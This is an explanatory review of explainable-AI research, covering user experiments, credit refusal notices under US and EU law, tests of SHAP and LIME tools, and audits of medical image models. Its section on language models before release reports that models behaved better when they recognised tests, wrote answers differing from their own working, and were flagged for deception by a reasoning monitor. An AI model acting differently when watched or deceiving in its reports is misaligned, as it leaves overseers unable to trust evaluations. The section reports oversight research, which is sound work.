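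Seeing the model's coefficients also made people worse at correcting an error. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model overpriced because it added $350,000 per bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. Participants who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the price less than those who could not. The researchers suspected that the extra detail distracted people from the odd layout. In their last experiment, they added a note pointing out unusual apartments, and the disadvantage essentially disappeared.

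These results weaken one argument for readable models, namely that a person who can read a model will catch its mistakes. They have little bearing on what an auditor could learn by studying the same coefficients for a week.

### Explanations compared with predictions alone

An experiment that compares people given a prediction and its explanation with people given no AI help measures the combined benefit of both. To isolate the effect of the explanation, some participants must see the prediction alone. Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues included all three conditions in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2021). They found that predictions tended to improve decisions, but found no conclusive evidence that explanations improved them further.

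*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combined 33 studies from 27 papers, all on classification tasks. The effects below are in standard deviations of participants' scores.

| Comparison | Effect | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Explained prediction against no AI | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| Explained prediction against prediction alone | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
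| The same, studies at low risk of bias only | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| The same, feature attributions only | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| The same, similar cases only | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| The same, counterfactuals only | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.52 means that a random person with an explained prediction scores higher than a random person without AI about 64% of the time. For an effect of 0.09, the figure is 52% to 53%. The 0.09 estimate may itself be too high, because studies at high risk of bias reported an effect of 0.28, and without them the average benefit was no longer statistically significant.

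The intervals overlap too much to rank the three types of explanation. Haag also counted only correct classifications and excluded experiments in which people predicted the model's output. The result for counterfactuals therefore does not show whether they help someone like our applicant find a change that would get her approved.

In some individual experiments, showing people similar training cases has helped them more than other explanations have. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (2026) describes two experiments by Chen and colleagues in which non-experts classified people from tables of personal data or from short biographies. Only the participants who saw similar cases did better overall than people who had no AI. On the tables, those who saw the model's important features highlighted did worse than people who had no AI. The group without AI did not see the model's predictions either, so the gain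 from similar cases includes whatever the predictions contributed.

### Explanations written by language models

Fluent text seems to be the most persuasive kind of explanation, which is a problem when the model is wrong. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 lay people to judge whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each person saw 12 images, and the AI was right about ten. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heatmap, similar images with the same diagnosis, or an explanation by GPT-4V, a language model that can read images. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy from the same people's judgements without AI.

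| Shown with the prediction | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Language model's explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Each step down the table brings a larger gain when the AI was right and a larger loss when it was wrong. Because there were only two possible answers, every extra error in the last column is an extra agreement with a wrong prediction. The explanations therefore raised agreement without making people better at judging the advice, and overall accuracy rose because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same, people would be less accurate with the language model's explanations than with the prediction alone once the AI's accuracy fell below about 58%.

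Better explanations were little more persuasive than worse ones. When the AI was right, lay people benefited from the language model's text even if dermatologists had rated it as poor. When the AI was wrong, the text tended to apply real criteria to ambiguous features, for example by calling a harmless mole asymmetrical. It rarely described signs of disease that weren't there.

Participants could not use the similar images to spot a wrong diagnosis either, because the software retrieved only images that shared the predicted diagnosis. An unrestricted search might have shown them that several look-alikes were harmless.

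In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people used a language model to answer factual questions. Explanations made them rely more on the model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. They relied less on wrong answers when the model also gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself, both of which give a reader something to check.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

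A trial with specialists found a larger benefit. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases, each with scans and a short history. One group had no AI. The others saw output from GPT-4, now an old model, as a plain diagnosis, a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

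| Output | Gain over no AI (points) | GPT-4's own accuracy | Followed when right | Followed when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain diagnosis | 5.0 | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| List of five (first item) | 2.5 | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether the explanation was correct. Only the gain from step-by-step reasoning was statistically significant, and it was 7.2 points larger than the gain from a plain diagnosis. The radiologists rated all three formats as about equally helpful, so a satisfaction survey would not have shown the difference.

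Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct the model's errors. This fits the comparison with the list, since radiologists accepted a wrong first item on the list at least twice as often as a wrong diagnosis given with reasoning. But they followed wrong advice about equally often when the diagnosis came without reasoning, which doesn't fit the conclusion. They also followed correct diagnoses slightly more often when the reasoning was wrong (94%) than when it was right (91%), which would be surprising if they were checking the steps.

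Part of the gain probably came from better advice. GPT-4 got the diagnosis right in 16 cases when asked to reason step by step, instead of 15. When the researchers kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, the reasoning group scored 94.0% and the plain-diagnosis group 89.6%, a difference that was not significant. But this check discards many of the cases in which the format could have mattered. Reasoning still had an advantage in a regression that kept all the cases and adjusted for the model's correctness.

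The trial is therefore reasonable evidence that step-by-step text can lead people to use good advice more often without also using bad advice more often. It is weaker evidence that the content of the reasoning caused this effect. One way to test that is to scramble the content and check whether the benefit remains. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* included such a test, in which physicians chose insulin doses after seeing each feature paired with another feature's contribution, but it covered only ten cases.

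### Whether experiments understate the benefit

Many experiments give lay people an unfamiliar task for half an hour, so explanations might do more for professionals who use a system every day. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) gives the most developed version of this argument. They re-examined 74 studies of people working with AI and found that the typical study had a single session, no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Without feedback, participants cannot learn which explanations accompany good advice.

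Berger and colleagues measured synergy, which is how far a person and an AI together outperform whichever of them is better alone. With explanations but no feedback, synergy was −0.31 standard deviations (95% interval −0.48 to −0.11). With both explanations and feedback, it was 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48). Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

Only ten of the studies gave any feedback, and none assigned it at random, so other differences between the studies may explain the contrast. The apartment experiments also count somewhat against the theory. Participants learned the true prices of ten apartments before the test began, yet visible coefficients still made them worse at correcting the model's price for the invented apartment. But all ten apartments were ordinary, so the feedback could not have taught participants how the model fails on unusual ones.

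Many professionals would lack this kind of feedback too. A lender finds out years later whether a borrower defaults, and never finds out whether a refused applicant would have repaid.

Studies of professionals do not show that expertise reliably makes explanations more useful. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, heatmaps did not prevent a biased model from misleading clinicians. Xu and colleagues asked 153 primary care physicians to name the skin disease in a photograph. A prediction alone raised their accuracy by 25.8 points, and a prediction with a language model's explanation raised it by 17.7 points, but the difference could be due to chance.

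Xu and colleagues report that wrong predictions hardly affected these physicians. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it. But without AI, the physicians named the right disease first in only 11.5% of cases, so their accuracy could hardly have fallen even if they had adopted every wrong prediction.

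The researchers also compared the physicians with 320 medical students on the same task and found that more of the students were "deferential", meaning they were right only when the AI was right. This measure has a similar flaw, because someone who ignored the AI and failed the two or three hard cases that it got wrong would count as deferential. The flaw also weakens the finding that lay people with lower unaided accuracy deferred more.

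Explanations were more helpful to experts in deciding whether to delegate a prediction to an AI. In *Knowing (Not) to Know*, domain experts made repeated predictions and could hand any of them over to an AI before seeing an answer that might sway them. Those who first received a global explanation of the AI became better at judging their own ability, and as a result they delegated more often and more effectively.

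Other experiments also suggest that it matters whether people form their own judgment before seeing the model's. In the apartment study, people who could see the model's coefficients corrected its mistakes better when they had given their own estimates first. Xu and colleagues had half their participants judge each image before seeing the AI's prediction. Final accuracy was about the same in either order, but among physicians who read a language model's explanation, the share who deferred to the AI was 19 points higher when they saw its prediction first. However, asking for a first opinion may make useful advice less effective. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when physicians saw them early, but had little effect once the physicians had formed a hypothesis.

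## Evidence from deployed systems

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires American lenders that refuse someone credit to give the applicant their principal reasons or say that the applicant can ask for them. This requirement applies to every kind of lending model, whether or not experiments show that explanations help.

### American refusal notices

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency, sets out the details in Regulation B and its official interpretation. Under the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the part of the interpretation on notices, the reasons "must relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A lender cannot leave out a principal reason because it seems unrelated to repaying a loan. If the age of the applicant's car counted heavily against her, the lender must name it in the notice. But the lender need not explain how or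 why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons, but advises that more than four are unlikely to help.

Lenders can choose how to select the reasons, and the interpretation gives two acceptable methods. Both select the factors on which the applicant's score fell furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants at or slightly above the passing score, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Both methods require each factor to have its own score, as on a scorecard. Our lender applies a joint penalty for short history and high utilisation, so neither factor has its own score and neither method can place them in the ranking. Lenders may also use any method that produces substantially similar results, but that is little help when the two example methods produce no result for comparison.

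The CFPB issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 stating that lenders' duty to give accurate reasons applies in full to complex algorithms. Shanklin and colleagues note that the agency withdrew both in 2025, along with much of its other guidance. The statute and the official interpretation did not change, so the duty remains, but lenders no longer have the agency's most direct statement of how it applies to models nobody can interpret.

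In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B. The amendment, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, took effect on 21 July, according to the Government Accountability Office's review *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The amendment kept the duty to send notices but removed the "effects test", under which a neutral-looking practice could count as discrimination because it disproportionately harmed a protected group. The National Consumer Law Center opposes the change and points out that the test had been in the regulation since 1977.

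The two rules are connected because Congress wanted notices partly to discourage discrimination. Shanklin and colleagues explain that notices mainly discourage direct discrimination, since a lender that must state its reasons will hesitate to act on race. A notice that cites a short credit history does not show whether the lender's use of credit history disadvantages a protected group. To find out, lenders look across many applicants for the features that drive differences between groups, often with the same software that selects reasons for notices. The CFPB expects its new rule to reduce spending on monitoring, according to GAO, so lenders may now do less of this analysis.

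### A bank's procedure for choosing reasons

In *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, Nair, Feng and colleagues at Wells Fargo (2022) proposed using Shapley values to select the reasons for a refusal. The procedure compares the refused applicant with one approved reference profile, divides their difference in log-odds among groups of related features, and selects the groups with the largest shares. Wells Fargo later applied for a patent on the procedure, but that does not show that the bank uses it.

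The researchers demonstrated it on simulated records of 50,000 credit-card customers, with ten features that imitated credit bureau data. Their model was a neural network constrained so that, for example, more missed payments could never lower the predicted risk. The constraint did not reduce accuracy. On new cases, the constrained network had an AUC (the chance that it ranks a random defaulter as riskier than a random non-defaulter) of 0.797, compared with 0.787 for a network without the constraint.

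One simulated applicant had a predicted default risk of 86%. Three of the four features that contributed most to her score were overlapping measures of late payment, so a notice with four reasons would have listed much the same reason three times. When the researchers grouped the related features, late payments accounted for 76% of the gap and the age of her credit history for 30%. The total exceeds 100% because her balances counted slightly in her favour.

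Lenders have to group features before calculating their contributions. The three late-payment measures contributed 4.55 when calculated separately but 4.48 as a group, and credit age's contribution rose from 1.57 to 1.79. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) warns that lenders cannot in general get a group's Shapley value by adding up the values Tree SHAP gives its members. It also notes that a group's share does not identify which item the lender should name. If revolving credit counted against an applicant, the problem could be high utilisation, a high balance or a low limit.

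The choice of reference causes a bigger problem. The simulated bank refused anyone with a default risk above 25%, but the reference profile had a risk of 1.6%. Another applicant had a risk of 29.4%, which put her log-odds of default 0.22 above the cut-off and 3.24 above the reference. More than nine-tenths of the gap that the procedure explained was therefore between risk levels that the bank would have approved.

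Nair and colleagues concluded that the bank had two important reasons for refusing the applicant, credit age (59% of the gap) and recent inquiries (36%), and that credit age was much more important. Inquiries showed little sign of interacting with the other features. With no recent inquiries, her risk would have been about 11%, and the bank would have approved her. Either reason alone was enough to explain the refusal, and recent inquiries drop out of the count after a year. The procedure also works with a reference close to the cut-off, as Shanklin and colleagues recommend.

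Nair and colleagues object to models whose predictions jump as an input changes, because two nearly identical applicants can then fall on opposite sides of the cut-off, with no explanation that would satisfy the one refused. Predictions from boosted trees do jump in this way, although the jumps may be small when there are many trees. Boosted trees were also the most accurate models in the largest public test of explanation tools for lending.

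### The FinRegLab and Stanford study

In a 2022 circular, since withdrawn, the CFPB reminded lenders to validate any method that only approximates a complex model, but it did not specify how. Blattner, Stark and colleagues (2023) examined how well the available tools worked in *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness*. The study was a collaboration between Stanford researchers and FinRegLab, a non-profit research centre whose funders for the project included JPMorgan Chase.

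One study used real credit bureau records of Americans who had applied for a credit card between November 2011 and May 2012. The training data covered about 313,000 people and the test data about 338,000. The models predicted serious delinquency, bankruptcy or a written-off card within two years. A logistic regression and a small neural network used 44 features, while a boosted-tree model and a larger neural network used all 652.

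The team then drew 3,000 people whose predicted risk under the boosted-tree model was above 10% and treated them as refused applicants, though lenders may not have refused them. Five companies and four open-source tools identified four features, or "drivers", behind each refusal.

Since nobody knew the correct drivers, the researchers used two response tests. In the first, they looked for another applicant with similar values on the four drivers and checked whether the model would approve that person. If it would, the four drivers could not fully explain the refusal. In the second, they changed the refused applicant's values on the four drivers, in her favour where possible, and measured the change in her predicted risk.

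| Model | How the tool chose the drivers | Similar applicants approved (low is good) | Average change in default risk | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees and large network | Largest positive SHAP values | 4% | −4 points | 13% |
| Boosted trees and large network | LIME | 28% | +1 point | 3% |
| Boosted trees and large network | At random | 33% | 0 | 2% |
| Logistic regression | Largest positive SHAP values | 9% | −7 points | 9% |
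| Logistic regression | LIME | 18% | −12 points | 16% |
| Logistic regression | At random | 27% | +1 point | 2% |

LIME was barely better than chance on the complex models in the first test and no better in the second. It did well on the logistic regression, probably because it explains a model by fitting a linear one. Two other tools ranked features by the absolute size of their SHAP values, and they left 15% to 24% of similar applicants approved on the complex models. A long record of mortgage payments may have a large negative SHAP value because it lowered the applicant's risk, but a tool that ignores the sign could list it as a reason for refusing her.

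Blattner and colleagues conclude that the type of tool matters more than the details of its implementation. That holds for the complex models, but less well for the logistic regression. Four tools chose the features with the largest positive SHAP values as drivers, yet changing those features reversed from 2% to 27% of refusals, depending on the tool. One company had considered only features that were continuous and always pushed risk in the same direction, which may explain some of the spread. A lender therefore learns little from a vendor's statement that its product "uses SHAP".

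**Agreement between tools.** On the complex models, two tools that used the largest positive SHAP values shared an average of 1.8 of their four drivers, while two LIME tools shared only 0.3. The researchers report that most of the disagreement among the good tools disappeared when they grouped the drivers into broader families, but their figures only partly support this. The overlap rose to 2.25 out of four with 14 families, such as loan balance or credit utilisation, and reached 3.1 only with four families based on type of loan product, which would be too vague for a notice. An applicant refused by one model could therefore receive noticeably different reasons depending on which good tool the lender had bought, and Regulation B allows this.

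**Routes to approval.** The researchers also asked the companies for changes that would get each applicant approved within a year. On average, the suggested changes worked for 80% of applicants with the logistic regression, 36% with the boosted trees and 27% with the large network. One company reached 98% on the boosted trees, but only by suggesting an average of 235 changes per person. The best result on the logistic regression was 100% with four changes per person, but more than half of those changes were larger than any the researchers had seen in a year of real data.

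The routes also overlapped little with the reasons for refusal. On most of the models, about a third of applicants received a route that included none of the four drivers behind their refusal. Two companies' routes for the same applicant usually had nothing in common. In a model with 652 features, each feature has a small effect, and the tools separately changed features that would change together in practice. Paying off a card, for example, changes a person's balance, utilisation and several averages at once. Many of the 3,000 applicants were also far above the cut-off, so the results may be too pessimistic about people who narrowly missed approval.

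**Accuracy.** The logistic regression had an AUC of 0.820 and the boosted trees 0.871. The trees may have done better partly because they had 652 features and the regression had 44. The companies also submitted six models of their own, including a combination of linear models and a 20-feature model designed to be easier to interpret. The results are anonymous, but the lowest AUC among the six was 0.844, so these two models each closed nearly half of the gap or more.

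None of the models in the study was in use. They imitated lenders' practice but were tested and revised less than a real model would be. The credit bureau also required the researchers to hide the names of some features from the companies, so nobody could turn the drivers of a decision into the wording of a notice. The study is good evidence about the software lenders can buy, but it does not show how accurate lenders' notices are. A model's owner can also choose or shape explanations to hide what the model relies on, and an applicant who sees only one notice would be unlikely to detect this.

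### European rights to an explanation

European law requires something closer to an account of how the decision was made. The General Data Protection Regulation entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions like these. In February 2025 the Court of Justice of the European Union decided case C-203/22, which began when a mobile phone company refused an Austrian customer a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The customer argued that she had not received the information the regulation requires.

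The court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result, which amounts to a counterfactual explanation. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

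The court's suggestion would be more useful to our applicant than an American notice. She could learn that lower utilisation alone would have got her approved, whereas Regulation B would let the lender write only "utilisation". However, the FinRegLab results suggest that statements of what would have changed the decision are hard to produce for models with hundreds of features.

The European Union's new consumer-credit rules have applied since 20 November 2026. When a lender uses automated processing to assess consumers' creditworthiness, Article 18 of Directive 2023/2225 allows them to ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, including its logic and risks, give their own view, and request a review by a person. It is too early to know what explanations lenders will provide.

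Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. It covers most of the uses the Act lists as high-risk, including credit scoring, but only where other EU law does not already provide the right. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date, but an amendment has postponed its duties for high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring. Until then, Article 86 may help little in practice, because the right applies only to systems that count as high-risk. Loan applicants will probably rely mainly on the two older laws in any case.

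### Audits of medical image models

Audits of medical models have found several that relied on shortcuts. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from different hospitals. The networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from. About 34% of the X-rays from one hospital showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% from another, so the hospital was a good predictor of the diagnosis. The networks often did worse on X-rays from a hospital not represented in the training data.

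DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) found a similar problem in networks that detected COVID-19. Heatmaps highlighted the markers that radiographers place at the edge of an X-ray, and performance dropped sharply on images from other hospitals. The drop is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the heatmaps, which can also highlight marks that are not shortcuts, as in Clark and colleagues' watermark experiments.

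A later audit by DeGrave and colleagues (2023) relied less on heatmaps. It examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. An image generator altered each photograph until the classifier changed its answer, and dermatologists described what had changed. The classifiers responded to patterns of pigment in the mole, as a dermatologist would, but also to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. This method needs an expert for every audit, but it tests whether changing the image changes the output, and it can reveal a shortcut that nobody had suspected. However, the generator can change several things at once, and the dermatologists must then guess which one mattered.

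Hill and colleagues (2024) showed how easily such shortcuts arise by training networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans. The networks did better than chance. A knee X-ray doesn't directly show what a patient eats or drinks, so the networks must have used clues to something else, such as where the patient lived or which machine took the image. Because most of these audits examined research models, they show what can go wrong in a hospital's product but not how often it does.

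### Language models before release

Developers of language models publish a system card with most major releases that describes their tests. In 2025, some of these cards began to report evidence from inside the model. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, Anthropic's researchers looked for the sparse features whose activation on test scenarios had increased most during the later stages of training. Several represented fake or suspicious content. When the researchers suppressed features of this kind, the model produced fewer statements that it was being tested, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

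This is a response test on a model that Anthropic then released. If the model behaved well partly because it recognised a test, its good scores elsewhere in the card may overstate how well it would behave in use. The intervention does not show by how much, because suppressing a sparse feature can also disturb other parts of the computation.

The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 provides weaker evidence. During training, the model sometimes worked out one answer to a problem but repeatedly wrote another. Sparse features that the researchers associated with panic and frustration were active during these episodes, but this does not show that the features caused the behaviour.

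Other system cards use the model's written reasoning as evidence. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, describes an automated monitor that read this reasoning in conversations chosen to resemble ordinary use. The monitor flagged deception in 2.1% of responses, compared with 4.8% for the earlier model o3, but it could detect only what the model wrote down.

All this evidence comes from the developers, and outsiders without access to the model's activations cannot repeat the tests on its internal features. The evidence also concerns the model's general behaviour, so a user cannot learn from a system card why a chatbot gave her a particular answer.

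### Disclosure of training data

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Developers of older models have until August 2027. Using the European Commission's template, developers name large public datasets and describe their other sources. For text collected from the web, most developers must list the top 10% of domains by the amount of content taken.

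California's law, AB 2013, took effect in January 2026 and covers generative AI systems offered to the public in the state. Developers must post a high-level summary that includes the sources of their datasets, the approximate number of data points, when the data was collected, and whether it included personal information or copyrighted works.

Neither summary would settle a question about coverage, such as whether a medical chatbot's training data included enough about a rare childhood disease. The European summary might show that the developer collected text from a large medical website, but not whether that text mentioned the disease. The Californian summary might give the size of a dataset of medical articles, but that would help little more, since a larger dataset can cover fewer facts than a smaller one. The summaries are more useful to a publisher who wants to know whether a developer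 took content from its site.

The refused applicant would get even less, since an ordinary credit-scoring model is neither general-purpose nor generative. The AI Act requires the data behind high-risk systems to be sufficiently representative of the people concerned, and the developer must document this. But the full documentation goes to regulators on request, and that duty has been postponed. An applicant who asked how many past borrowers resembled her would have no clear right to the number under either law.

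### What organisations use

Surveys suggest that organisations mostly use explanations internally. Bhatt and colleagues (2020) interviewed about 50 people at some 30 organisations and found that most deployed explanation tools helped engineers debug models, and few served the people affected by the models' decisions.

In a 2024 survey of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, 81% of firms that used or planned to use AI reported some method of explanation. Feature importance was the most common, at 72%, followed by Shapley values at 64%. Both methods became unreliable guides to the data when features were correlated in the simulation by the Bank's own staff. Only 34% of firms said they completely understood the AI they used, while 46% reported a partial understanding, which the two institutions attributed mainly to models bought from other companies.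 The firms described their own practice, so the figures don't show how well they apply the methods or whether customers see the results.

FinRegLab's *Explainability & Fairness in Machine Learning for Credit Underwriting* (2023), which draws on interviews with lenders and vendors, reports that some American lenders limit a model's complexity before they build it, some explain a complex model afterwards, and some do both. It estimates that machine-learning models determine the outcome of hundreds of thousands of credit applications every week.

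Before sending an applicant a letter, a lender usually matches the features that the software identifies to a list of standard reasons, such as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Blattner and colleagues found that few of the companies in their study did this matching for clients, so lenders generally do it themselves. When a model has several hundred features, reducing the explanation to at most four phrases could lose much of the accuracy that the lender paid for. Neither the tests of explanation software nor the surveys measure this loss.
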